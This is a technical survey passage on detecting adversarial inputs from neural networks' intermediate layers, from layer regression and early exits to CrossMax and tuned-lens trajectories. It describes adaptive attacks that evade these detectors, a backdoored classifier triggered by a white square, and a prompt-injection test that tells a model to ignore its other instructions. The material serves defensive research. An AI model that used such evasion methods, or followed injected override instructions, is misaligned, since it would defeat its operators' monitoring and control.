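Their main comparison uses the 5th to 7th layers for this network and dataset. The predictor trains only on clean images, but attack results influenced the choice of layers. A defender facing an unfamiliar attack wouldn't have those results, and the gap between 0.97 and 0.75 shows how much the choice can matter.

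The best-known figures for layer regression come from the 2024 version, which reports 672 combinations of seven attacks, two datasets (ImageNet and CIFAR-100), six classifiers and eight defences. Layer regression was one of the eight defences, so it was tested in 84 of the combinations. Its average AUROC was 97.6%, compared with 82.9% for the next best defence, VLAD, which checks the classifier's answer against that of a separate model trained on images and text. These percentages are not the share of attacks that each defence caught.

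These three figures are not in the published version, which moved VLAD out of the large comparison because it is slow to run. In that comparison, layer regression averaged 0.98 and the best of the six remaining defences averaged 0.64. In a smaller test with 1,000 images and three classifiers, VLAD averaged 0.88, while layer regression tied at 0.99 with EPS-AD, a detector that uses an image-generating diffusion model. Layer regression takes 0.0004 seconds per image and EPS-AD takes 3 seconds, so layer regression is about 7,500 times faster, although the figure in the paper's text is 1.3 million.

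The six lightweight defences were weak baselines. Five were designed to clean up an image before classification, for example by JPEG compression. Mumcu and Yilmaz turned them into detectors by flagging an image if cleaning changed the predicted class. The sixth, feature squeezing, had an AUROC of 0.01 in one setting, meaning it almost always ranked clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. The comparison included no other detector that uses hidden layers, so it can't show whether predicting a layer works better than counting neighbours or measuring Mahalanobis distances.

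The method also worked on other kinds of data. It averaged 0.93 on attacks against video classifiers, slightly ahead of VLAD's 0.91, and 0.99 on a simple attack against a speech recogniser. The prediction error reflected something other than the number of wrong words in the transcript. In one pair of speech clips, the recogniser made fewer errors on the attacked clip than on the clean one, yet the attacked clip's prediction error was more than ten times as large (1.6 against 0.13).

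Mumcu and Yilmaz also tested an adaptive attack on a vision transformer. The attacker ran 200 steps of PGD to increase the classifier's error while reducing the detector's prediction error, weighting the two goals equally. To counter this, the detector joined its layer slices in a random order for each input. Its AUROC fell from 0.99 against ordinary PGD to between 0.78 and 0.81 against the adaptive attack.

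A determined attacker might do better, for two reasons. First, the AUROC hardly changed as the limit on the change to each pixel rose from 4 to 128 brightness levels out of 255. Every image allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so a well-optimised attack should have improved as the limit rose. The lack of improvement suggests that the search was getting stuck. Second, the three slices can be arranged in only six ways, so an attacker could optimise against every possible random order at once. Mumcu and Yilmaz don't report such an attack, or a result without the random order, and they call for more research on this threat. No outside group appears to have published an attempt to break layer regression.

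### Where the change grows

Layer regression compares early layers with the last one, without asking where in between the change happened. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, propose that an attack's effect grows sharply at a small number of layers. The latest version of their paper states this in terms of growth from one layer to the next. For an original image $x$ and its altered version $x'$, they compute the average squared change at each layer, and then the factor by which that change grows at the next:

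$$d_\ell=\frac{\lVert h_\ell(x')-h_\ell(x)\rVert_2^2}{D_\ell},\qquad A_\ell=\frac{d_{\ell+1}}{d_\ell+\kappa}.$$

$D_\ell$ is the length of the hidden state, and $\kappa$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the average squared change is 0.01 at one layer and 0.5 at the next, the growth factor is about 50.

Some layers amplify any change, so a large growth factor can't be judged without a reference. Yun and colleagues crop images, flip them and add random noise, and record the growth factors that these harmless edits produce. The upper bound for each step is the average of those factors plus three standard deviations. The few-large-shifts assumption is that an attack pushes at least one growth factor above its bound, and that a few steps account for most of the total growth.

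They tested the assumption on four classifiers and three datasets. At least one factor exceeded its bound for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly edited ones, which is good evidence for the first part of the assumption. For the second part, they found that the largest factor made up 70% of the total on attacked images. But they give no matching figure for harmless edits, and a layer that amplifies everything would dominate the total there too.

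The largest jump also occurred in different places on different datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was most often the final step, from the last hidden state to the class scores. On CIFAR-100 it was between two late blocks of layers, and on ImageNet it was late in two classifiers and at the first step in the other two. A detector that checked only one fixed layer would therefore miss many of the jumps.

### Recovery Testing

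A defender who receives a doctored image doesn't have the original, and so can't compute any of these growth factors. Yun and colleagues replace the missing original with predictions, which run in the opposite direction to layer regression's. For each middle layer $\ell$, they train a small network $R_\ell$ on clean images to reconstruct that layer's hidden state from the last one. The reconstruction error is

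$$e_\ell(x)=\big\lVert h_\ell(x)-R_\ell(h_L(x))\big\rVert_2^2.$$

The error is large when the middle state and the last state don't match. Yun and colleagues prove that an attack increases the error at a layer if it moves the hidden state there more than it moves the reconstruction, by a margin of twice the usual error on clean images. By the same reasoning, the error also rises in the opposite case, where the last state has become that of a bus and the reconstruction has changed with it, but the middle state still looks like that of a panda.

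Recovery Testing (RT) then combines the size of the errors with how unevenly they are spread. With $n$ reconstructed layers, a softmax first turns the errors into shares $p_\ell$ that add up to 1. The entropy $H(p)$ is highest, at $\ln n$, when all the shares are equal. The score is

$$\mathrm{RT}(x)=\big(\ln n-H(p)\big)\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_\ell e_\ell(x)\Big),\qquad p_\ell=\frac{e^{\,e_\ell(x)}}{\sum_j e^{\,e_j(x)}}.$$

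The first factor is zero when every layer has the same error and grows as the errors concentrate in one layer. The second is the logarithm of the average error. In each of the invented cases below, four layers have a total error of 16.

| Errors at the four layers | Concentration | Log of average error | RT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3, 7 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| 1, 1, 1, 13 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.92 |

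A plain average would give the three inputs the same score, as would DkNN's sum of disagreements. RT scores them differently, and even the mild imbalance in the second row gets most of the maximum score because the softmax exaggerates differences.

However, the formula also gives a score of zero when the error is 100 at every layer, so an attacker can lower RT by evening out the errors without making the hidden states any more consistent. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that either evening out or concentrating the errors can lower the score. Concentrating them lowers the score instead of raising it when the average error is below 1, because the logarithm of the average is then negative.

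The concentration factor also contributes little in practice. On CIFAR-10, RT had an average AUROC of 0.964 over five attacks. Removing the concentration factor lowered it to 0.954, while removing the average error lowered it to 0.864. Detection therefore depends mostly on how large the errors are, and only a little on whether they are confined to a few layers.

### Logit-layer Testing and the combined score

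RT can't check the final step, from the last hidden state to the class scores (the logits), because there is no later layer from which to reconstruct the logits. On CIFAR-10, the largest jump usually occurred at this step. Logit-layer Testing (LT) checks it by altering the input slightly and comparing the change in the answer to the change in the hidden states.

The alterations are up to six learned transformations of the image. Each begins as no change at all, and training on clean images adjusts it so that it disturbs the hidden states while leaving the answer alone. For transformation $g$, let $\Delta_{\text{out}}^{(g)}$ be the squared distance between the altered image's class probabilities and a vector with a 1 for the originally predicted class and 0 elsewhere. Let $\Delta_{\text{mid}}^{(g)}$ be the average squared change in the hidden states. With $H(x)$ as the entropy of the unaltered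 input's class probabilities,

$$\mathrm{LT}(x)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Big[\ln\!\big(H(x)\,\Delta_{\text{out}}^{(g)}+\kappa\big)-\ln\!\big(\Delta_{\text{mid}}^{(g)}+\kappa\big)\Big].$$

Suppose one transformation changes the hidden states of two images by 4. For a clean image with an entropy of 0.2 and an output change of 0.02, LT is about −6.9. LT is higher for a doctored image, about −2.3, because its entropy is 0.5 and its output changes by 0.8 for the same change in hidden states.

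The combined detector, RLT, ranks each of the two scores against those of clean images and converts the rank to a standard normal value, so that the median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96. It then squares the two values and adds them. An input at the 97.5th percentile on one test and the median on the other scores 3.84, slightly more than the 3.28 for an input at the 90th percentile on both. Squaring also makes unusually low scores count as suspicious, which partly compensates for RT's odd behaviour when errors are small.

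RLT's AUROC against static attacks was at least 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.91 on ImageNet. It was lower on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, at 0.88 against the fast gradient sign method and 0.85 against PGD. RLT's extra networks had 1.5 times as many parameters as the CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with about 12 times for the detector by He and colleagues that checks altered copies of the input. High AUROC again coincided with many misses at strict thresholds. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255 (about 0.03), RLT caught 87% of fast gradient sign attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 58% at 1%.

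Yun and colleagues set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate and measured 5.6% on separate clean images. The rate rose to 79% on pixelated images and 35% on images with strong random noise. Recalibrating the threshold on images with the same defect brought both rates back to about 5%. However, a defender can recalibrate only after learning that the inputs have changed, and a single threshold may not suit a service that receives both clean and degraded images.

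### Attacks on the combined detector

Yun and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on their CIFAR-10 classifier. They counted the system as withstanding an attack if the classifier still gave the right answer or the detector flagged the image. The first attack was Orthogonal-PGD, which another group designed to test detectors. The attacker has to fool the classifier and evade the detector, and each step toward one goal leaves out the part that would undo progress on the other, so the attacker doesn't have to weigh the two goals. At a false positive rate of 5%, the system withstood 75% of attempts when each pixel could change by up to 0.01, and 34% when the limit was about 0.03. He and colleagues' detector did better at the smaller limit and worse at the larger one.

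The second attack added RLT to the attacker's objective. Ranking scores among clean images has no useful gradient, so the attacker used a smooth approximation when computing gradients. With a pixel limit of about 0.03 and 50 steps, the system withstood only 21% to 23% of attempts, depending on the weight given to the detector. The detector had caught 99% of ordinary PGD attacks at the same pixel limit and false positive rate.

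The attack succeeded even though its two goals conflicted. On nearly all images that ordinary PGD had made the classifier get wrong, the pixel changes that would increase the classifier's error pointed away from those that would lower RT, with a median cosine similarity of −0.76. This conflict makes each step less efficient, but it doesn't rule out an image that satisfies both goals. The figures may also overstate the detector's performance, because Yun and colleagues averaged over five random starts, whereas a real attacker could try all five on each image and keep whichever worked. They list restarts and stronger optimisation among the tests still to be done.

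The detector was more useful alongside a classifier trained on adversarial examples. Adding RLT to one such classifier raised the share of adaptive attacks withstood from 56% to 83%. The attacker then has to both fool the classifier and evade the detector, so the detector no longer has to catch every attack.

Yun and colleagues ran all these tests themselves, and no independent group appears to have published an attempt to break RLT. Neither Yun's group nor Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the other's detector. The two detectors' results against adaptive attacks aren't directly comparable, because layer regression's AUROC of about 0.8 averages over every threshold, while RLT's 21% to 23% applies at one threshold. Layer regression might do no better than RLT if measured the same way.

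## Intermediate classifiers that disagree with the final answer

Layer regression and Recovery Testing compare hidden states, which are hard to interpret. A defender can instead attach a small classifier to each of several middle layers and check whether it predicts the same class as the whole network.

Engineers mostly use intermediate classifiers, or early exits, to save computation. As *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) explains, the network stops at the first exit whose highest class probability passes a threshold, so easy images never reach the later layers. The paper also presents an attack that manipulates where inputs exit to leak private information about them. A detector instead runs the whole network and compares the answers from all the exits.

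### Attaching the classifiers

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, add six exits to a standard image classifier, at the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its total computation. In each exit, a pooling step shrinks the layer's output, and a single fully connected layer turns the result into class probabilities. With pooling, the exits increase the network to at most about three times its original size, compared with up to 18 times without it.

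The defender can freeze the original network and train only the exits, which leaves the network's own answers unchanged, or train the network and its exits together from scratch. Joint training makes the exits more accurate and often improves the final answer as well, but it produces a new network, so it doesn't help a defender who wants to monitor an existing one.

Exits on a frozen network can still be accurate. Kaya and colleagues tested VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The network classified 58.6% of the test images correctly, and its last exit 59.3%.

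### Overthinking and the confusion score

An exit can outperform the full network because later layers sometimes change a correct answer to a wrong one. Kaya and colleagues say a network "overthinks" an image if any exit classifies it correctly before the final layer. Usually the final answer is also correct, and the extra layers only waste computation. On CIFAR-10, 95% of images didn't need the network's full depth.

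In other cases, overthinking is destructive. VGG-16 misclassified 41% of the Tiny ImageNet test images, but at least one exit was right on about two in five of those. For one image, the first exit recognised a banana from its overall shape, while the final layer relied on the exposed top of the fruit and classified it as ice cream. The count probably overstates how often the network reaches a stable right answer and then loses it, because it includes every misclassified image that any of the six exits got right, and the exits make different mistakes.

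A defender can't see which exit is right, but can see that they disagree. Kaya and colleagues measure this with a confusion score. If $p(x)$ is the final layer's list of class probabilities and $q_i(x)$ is the list from exit $i$, the score is

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{6}\lVert p(x)-q_i(x)\rVert_1-\mu\Big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the sum on the training images. The distance between two lists is the total of the absolute differences. Suppose the final probabilities for dog, car and cat are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. An exit with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 adds 1.2 to the sum. An exit with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 adds 0.6, even though it also answers "car", because it is less confident. Like DkNN's count of neighbours, the sum doesn't record which layers disagreed.

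On the Tiny ImageNet test images, the confusion score averaged −0.29 when VGG-16 was right and 0.71 when it was wrong. Only 5.5% of the misclassified images had a confusion score below the average for correctly classified ones. By comparison, 24% of the misclassified images had a network confidence above the average for correctly classified ones. A detector that used the average confusion score of correctly classified images as its threshold would miss only 5.5% of the errors, but it would also flag too large a share of the correct answers to be usable.

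These were ordinary mistakes on unmanipulated photographs. Kaya and colleagues also examined a backdoored VGG-16 that classified almost any CIFAR-10 image as a dog if it had a small white square in the corner. They added exits to the trained network and measured accuracy on images with the square.

| Where the answer comes from | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|
| 4th exit | 87% |
| 5th exit | 76% |
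| 6th exit | 38% |
| Final layer | 12% |

The backdoor took effect mainly in the last part of the network. When Kaya and colleagues let the network stop at the first exit with a confidence above 0.8, accuracy on triggered images rose from 12% to 84%, and the share classified as dogs fell from 98% to 17%. About a tenth of the images probably did show dogs, so the backdoor had nearly stopped working. But the attacker hadn't expected the exits, and one who controls training could try to make the trigger take effect in earlier layers. This experiment didn't test that.

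### Disagreement as an alarm

In *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*, Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022) used the same kind of disagreement to detect adversarial examples. Their transformer classifies chest X-rays as normal or tuberculous and retinal photographs as normal or diseased. They found that attacks changed the hidden states of the first few blocks of layers much less than those of the last few, so they attached classifiers to the first five blocks and compared all six answers, including the final one.

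The detector's score uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and has no upper limit. The detector computes it for every ordered pair of classifiers, squares the values, adds them up and takes the square root. A single pair of confident but opposite answers can therefore produce a high score. On inputs that had fooled the original model, the average AUROC was 0.93 for four iterative attacks, but only 0.76 for the fast gradient sign method on retinal photographs.

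Almalik and colleagues also let the six classifiers vote on the diagnosis. On retinal photographs, most of the iterative attacks reduced the original model's accuracy to zero, while the vote was right 77% to 79% of the time. But voting lowered accuracy on unaltered retinal photographs from 97.6% to 85.6%, a serious loss for a medical test. For chest X-rays, the loss was under two percentage points.

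The attacker in these tests knew everything about the original model but didn't know that the intermediate classifiers existed. Almalik and colleagues left testing against an attacker with full knowledge to future work, although they cite earlier research in which attacks on vision transformers became stronger when they targeted several intermediate representations together.

### Attacks that leave the middle layers unaffected

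In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) examined where an attack takes effect by attaching a linear classifier to every layer of ResNet152, a deep image classifier. They then changed the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by up to 8/255 to alter the network's final answer. The classifiers at most layers were nearly as accurate on the attacked images as on clean ones. The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the very last layers.

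They then attacked individual layers. An attack on the classifier at one layer reduced that classifier's accuracy to zero, but mostly affected only layers at a similar depth. Attacks on early, middle or late layers each left the other two groups largely unaffected. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call this adversarial layer de-correlation.

The finding is good evidence that an attack aimed at one depth leaves traces of the original class at other depths. None of these attacks targeted all the layers together, so an attack that did might still succeed.

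Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggested that a defender could treat disagreement as a warning that someone has tampered with the image, or could use the middle layers to recover the right answer. They attempted the second, which they describe as strictly harder. Their defence combines the layers' answers and also changes the network's input.

The change replaces one image with four versions of it. For CIFAR images, which are 32 pixels wide, the versions are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide. The defence adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels, slightly varies its contrast and colour, and enlarges the smaller ones so that all four are the same size. The network receives the four versions stacked as 12 colour channels instead of the usual three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small involuntary movements of the human eye, which constantly shift the image on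 the retina.

### Combining the layers with CrossMax

When several classifiers are combined by averaging their scores for each class, one classifier with an extreme score can outweigh all the others, so an attacker may need to fool only that one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan modeled a different rule, CrossMax, on the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

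Let $z_{\ell c}$ be the score that the classifier at layer $\ell$ gives to class $c$ before the softmax. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, and then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. The combined score for a class is the median over the layers:

$$u_{\ell c}=z_{\ell c}-\max_{c'}z_{\ell c'},\qquad v_{\ell c}=u_{\ell c}-\max_{\ell'}u_{\ell' c},\qquad y_c=\operatorname*{median}_{\ell}\,v_{\ell c}.$$

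The predicted class is the one with the highest $y_c$. Here are invented scores for dog, car and cat, in that order, on a picture of a dog that an attacker has altered to make the network's late layer predict "car".

| | Original scores | After first subtraction | After second subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 4, 1, 3 | 0, −3, −1 | 0, −3, 0 |
| Middle layer | 5, 2, 1 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, −3 |
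| Late layer | 2, 12, 0 | −10, 0, −12 | −10, 0, −11 |
| **Average** | 3.7, 5.0, 1.3 | −3.3, −2.0, −5.7 | −3.3, −2.0, −4.7 |
| **Median** | 4, 2, 1 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, −3 |

A plain average of the original scores gives "car", because the late layer's 12 outweighs the other two layers. CrossMax gives "dog". If the attacker raised the 12 to 100, the average score for "car" would rise from 5 to about 34, but the CrossMax result wouldn't change.

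The result in this example depends on taking the median, because the average is still highest for "car" after both subtractions. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's tests, the subtractions also mattered, and so did their order. On an ensemble of ten separate networks under attack, accuracy was 4% with no subtraction, 22% with both in the order above, and zero with the order reversed.

If all three layers gave identical scores, the second subtraction would make every entry zero and the three classes would tie, even if one class scored far higher than the others. CrossMax works in practice because scores for the wrong classes usually vary from layer to layer, while the right class gets a zero at every layer that ranks it first.

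When the classifiers all belong to one network, CrossMax uses the third-highest score for each class instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate than late ones. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call this a self-ensemble. They tested it with the version of AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, that is meant for defences that use randomness. The table gives accuracy on clean images and on images with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

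| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four resolutions alone | 89.2% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| With CrossMax over the layers | 87.1% | 53.1% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Three such networks combined | 90.2% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| The same, with light adversarial training | 87.0% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 51.3% |
| Best earlier defence | – | 73.7% | – | 42.7% |

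Accuracy on attacked images is usually called robust accuracy. The results were remarkable because the best earlier defences had relied on extensive training on adversarial examples, while the models in the first three rows had no such training. However, the CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about four percentage points, and the claimed lead of about five points could easily be due to chance.

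### Gradient masking

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found that these figures greatly overstated the defence's strength because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient of little use to an attacker without eliminating the adversarial examples.

CrossMax is prone to this because its result depends on a few selected scores. In the example above, the gradient gives the attacker no information about the late layer's score for "car", because changing that score slightly doesn't affect the result. As the image changes, CrossMax selects different scores, and the gradient can change abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had presented this switching as an advantage because the attacker's target keeps changing. The random noise and shifts make the gradient even less reliable.

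Zhang and colleagues found two signs of gradient masking. The network's error changed in sharp spikes as they changed an image by small amounts, but a gradient is useful only if the error changes fairly smoothly. The standard attack also passed only 60% of the cases in a unit test that a competent attack should pass almost every time.

Their own attack replaced CrossMax with a plain average while searching for adversarial images. The average has a smooth gradient that depends on every layer, so the search could push all the layers towards the wrong class together. They then tested the resulting images on the full defence, including CrossMax. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, robust accuracy fell from about 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from about 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

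In *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, Keller Jordan tested CrossMax on an ensemble of ten separate networks, without the multi-resolution input. When the attack used CrossMax's own gradients, the ensemble's accuracy was 77.8%. A plain average of the same networks scored 78.4% on the same images, so the attack had mostly failed to produce adversarial images. When the attack used the plain average's gradients, accuracy fell to 2.2% with CrossMax and 2.4% with the average, so CrossMax added no real robustness in this test. The attack that ignored CrossMax did far better than the one aimed at it, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

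Fort and Lakshminarayanan had thought gradient masking unlikely. In one test on CIFAR-100, they replaced the selected score with an average, and robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They reasoned that accuracy would have collapsed if the selection had been masking gradients. But the network in that test still had its random noise and shifts and had received light adversarial training, either of which could have kept robust accuracy up without the selection.

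### The error in the first evaluation

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation reported robust accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced part of that result to a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the pixel changes in each round to 8/255, but it measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes accumulated. The largest change was about 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three, and it could have reached 160/255 after 20. In an example Fort published, the change was 83/255, more than ten times the limit and plainly visible.

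Fort found the error in December 2024 and Zhang confirmed it by email. Florian Tramèr, Zhang's co-author on the evaluation, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the revised version, which keeps every image within the limit. The correction raised the defence's robust accuracy, but only to a small fraction of what Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported.

Fort also ran his own adaptive attack within the limit. He used the full self-ensemble over 54 layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues had tested a weaker version based on his public demonstration code. He measured a preliminary robust accuracy of just over 20% on CIFAR-100. The stronger network may well explain why this is higher than 14%, but it is less than half of the 46% in the original paper.

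He argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures, because they had changed what the image showed. At a lecture, he displayed an altered image of a house that the network classified as a road, and an altered image of the sea that it classified as a mountain. The audience mostly agreed with the network. The demonstration used two images and a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't show how often attacks change what people see.

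Zhang and colleagues didn't dispute that attacks on the defence produce noise resembling the attacker's chosen class, and described this as perhaps more convincing than the defence's results against standard attacks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had demonstrated the effect by adjusting a plain grey image until the network classified it as, say, an apple. The result looked like an apple to people too, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network produces something like static. The two had proposed that a model whose adversarial images look meaningful to people will also be robust. The low robust accuracy in the revised evaluation is evidence against that hypothesis, at least in its strong form.

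Using several resolutions has also helped with attacks and image generation. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built an attack by adding up changes at different resolutions. With pixel changes of up to 30/255, their altered photograph of a sea turtle led GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus to describe a cannon, though Gemini Advanced still described a turtle. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) continues the work on image generation and produces varied pictures from models trained only to recognise images.

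The evaluations tested the combined answer, not whether disagreement between the exits could be used to flag an input. Flagging is easier because it doesn't require knowing which layers are right. But an attack on the average pushes every layer towards the same wrong class, so it would probably also reduce the disagreement.

### Following one class through the layers

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, use the middle layers' answers both to detect adversarial images and to correct them. Their method needs no trained exits. It stores each class's average hidden state at every layer, and these averages form the class's path through the network. For a new image, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the image's hidden state and each class's average at every layer, adds up the similarities along each path, and flags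 the image if even the highest total is low.

Tracking the same class across layers fixes a weakness in the Mahalanobis detector, which chooses the closest class separately at each layer. Suppose a doctored image of a panda has a similarity of 0.9 to pandas and 0.3 to buses at one layer, but 0.3 to pandas and 0.9 to buses at a later one. Choosing the closest class at each layer gives 0.9 both times, which looks normal. Tracking either class through both layers gives an average of 0.6.

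On CIFAR-10, the detector caught about 80% of adversarial images on one network and had a detection accuracy of 83% on another, an ordinary 18-layer one. When it flags an image, three middle layers vote on the class. On the 18-layer network, this raised accuracy on attacked images from 4.9% to 46.1%, close to the 50.7% achieved with adversarial training, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.2% to 80.0%. Only flagged images can get a new answer, so the detector must have flagged at least 12% of the clean images.

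Sun and colleagues say that the method needs no prior information about attacks, but they used adversarial images to set the threshold and to choose which layers vote. Their attack targeted only the original network, not the detector. Like the Mahalanobis score, the similarities have a usable gradient, but no one appears to have published an attack that exploits it.

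## Reading a language model's prediction at every layer

A language model needs no extra exits, because its own unembedding can turn any layer's hidden state into a prediction of the next token.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced this technique in 2020 and called it the logit lens. If $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $\text{Norm}$ is the rescaling step that the model applies just before it, the prediction at layer $\ell$ is

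$$p_\ell=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The last layer's prediction, $p_L$, is the model's real output. An earlier layer's prediction is what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream. The sequence $p_1,\dots,p_L$ is called the prediction trajectory.

The logit lens is unreliable because it ignores what the remaining layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models. On two of these, BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. The lens also favours some words regardless of the text. To measure this bias, they averaged its predictions at each layer over many texts and computed the KL divergence from the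 final layer's average. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differ by only 0.0068 bits.

They identify two causes. The later layers' updates don't average out to zero, so leaving them out shifts the prediction. The layers also represent the same information in somewhat different directions, so the unembedding misreads the early ones. Their tuned lens corrects for both:

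$$p_\ell=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average contribution of the missing layers, and the matrix $A_\ell$ maps layer $\ell$'s directions to the last layer's. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, using ordinary text, to bring $p_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This requires no labels and took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. A lens trained on a base model worked as well, or nearly as well, on a version fine-tuned for chat.

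### What a trajectory can reveal

Suppose a 36-layer model classifies a film review as positive or negative. The invented figures below give the probability of "positive" at six depths. In the third row, the review is positive, but someone has added an instruction to answer "negative".

| Layer | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
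| Negative review | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Positive review with injected instruction | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The final answer to the injected prompt looks like the answer to any negative review, but the trajectory differs, rising for 24 layers and then collapsing. A detector trained only on the first two kinds of trajectory could flag the third without needing examples of attacks.

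Belrose and colleagues tested this idea on Pythia 12B with nine multiple-choice tasks. They attacked the model with an instruction to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log probability of every answer option at every layer and joined these numbers into one vector. They fitted two standard outlier detectors to vectors from clean prompts only. One, the local outlier factor, flags a point if other points are much sparser around it than around its nearest neighbours. The table gives this detector's AUROC with each lens. The fourth column shows a baseline that uses a variant of the Mahalanobis distance on the hidden state of a single middle layer.

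| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | One middle layer | Accuracy, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67% → 0% |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54% → 0% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54% → 0% |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 61% → 7% |
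| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 83% → 49% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 73% → 32% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 44% → 25% |
| SciQ (science) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 96% → 63% |
| MC TACO (common sense about time) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) |

The tuned lens separated attacked from clean prompts perfectly, to two decimal places, on all five classification tasks. The baseline did too, and it did much better on MC TACO and clearly worse only on ARC-Challenge. The experiment shows that a detector built from clean data alone can catch this attack on some tasks, but not that the detector has to follow the prediction from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues suspect that combining the two methods would help, since the baseline uses a detailed description of one layer and the tuned lens method uses a brief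 description of every layer.

### The 2026 re-test

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 and two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They added a tenth task, LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning. Because a full tuned lens becomes very large on big models, they also trained a smaller version in which $A_\ell$ can differ from the identity matrix in only a limited number of directions. The table gives average AUROCs for the local outlier factor.

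| | GPT-2 | Llama 3, 8B | Llama 3, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, five classification tasks | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Cheaper tuned lens, same five tasks | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Logit lens, all ten tasks | 0.844 | 0.920 | 0.862 |
| Cheaper tuned lens, all ten tasks | 0.834 | 0.893 | 0.889 |

On the classification tasks, the plain logit lens now did as well as the trained one. Pettyjohn and colleagues say the large gap in the original results appears to be specific to Pythia models. That may be right, but they didn't rerun a Pythia model, and they changed the prompts and rescaled the detector's inputs. The original gap also depended on the outlier detector. On BoolQ, the logit lens scored 0.61 with the local outlier factor but 0.89 with the other detector, an isolation forest.

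The averages over all ten tasks are lower because detection was again weak on knowledge questions. On the 70B model, the trained lens had an AUROC of 0.80 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 on SciQ, while the logit lens had 0.68 and 0.56. Training the lens didn't help consistently, since the logit lens had the higher average on the 8B model.

### What the detector picks up

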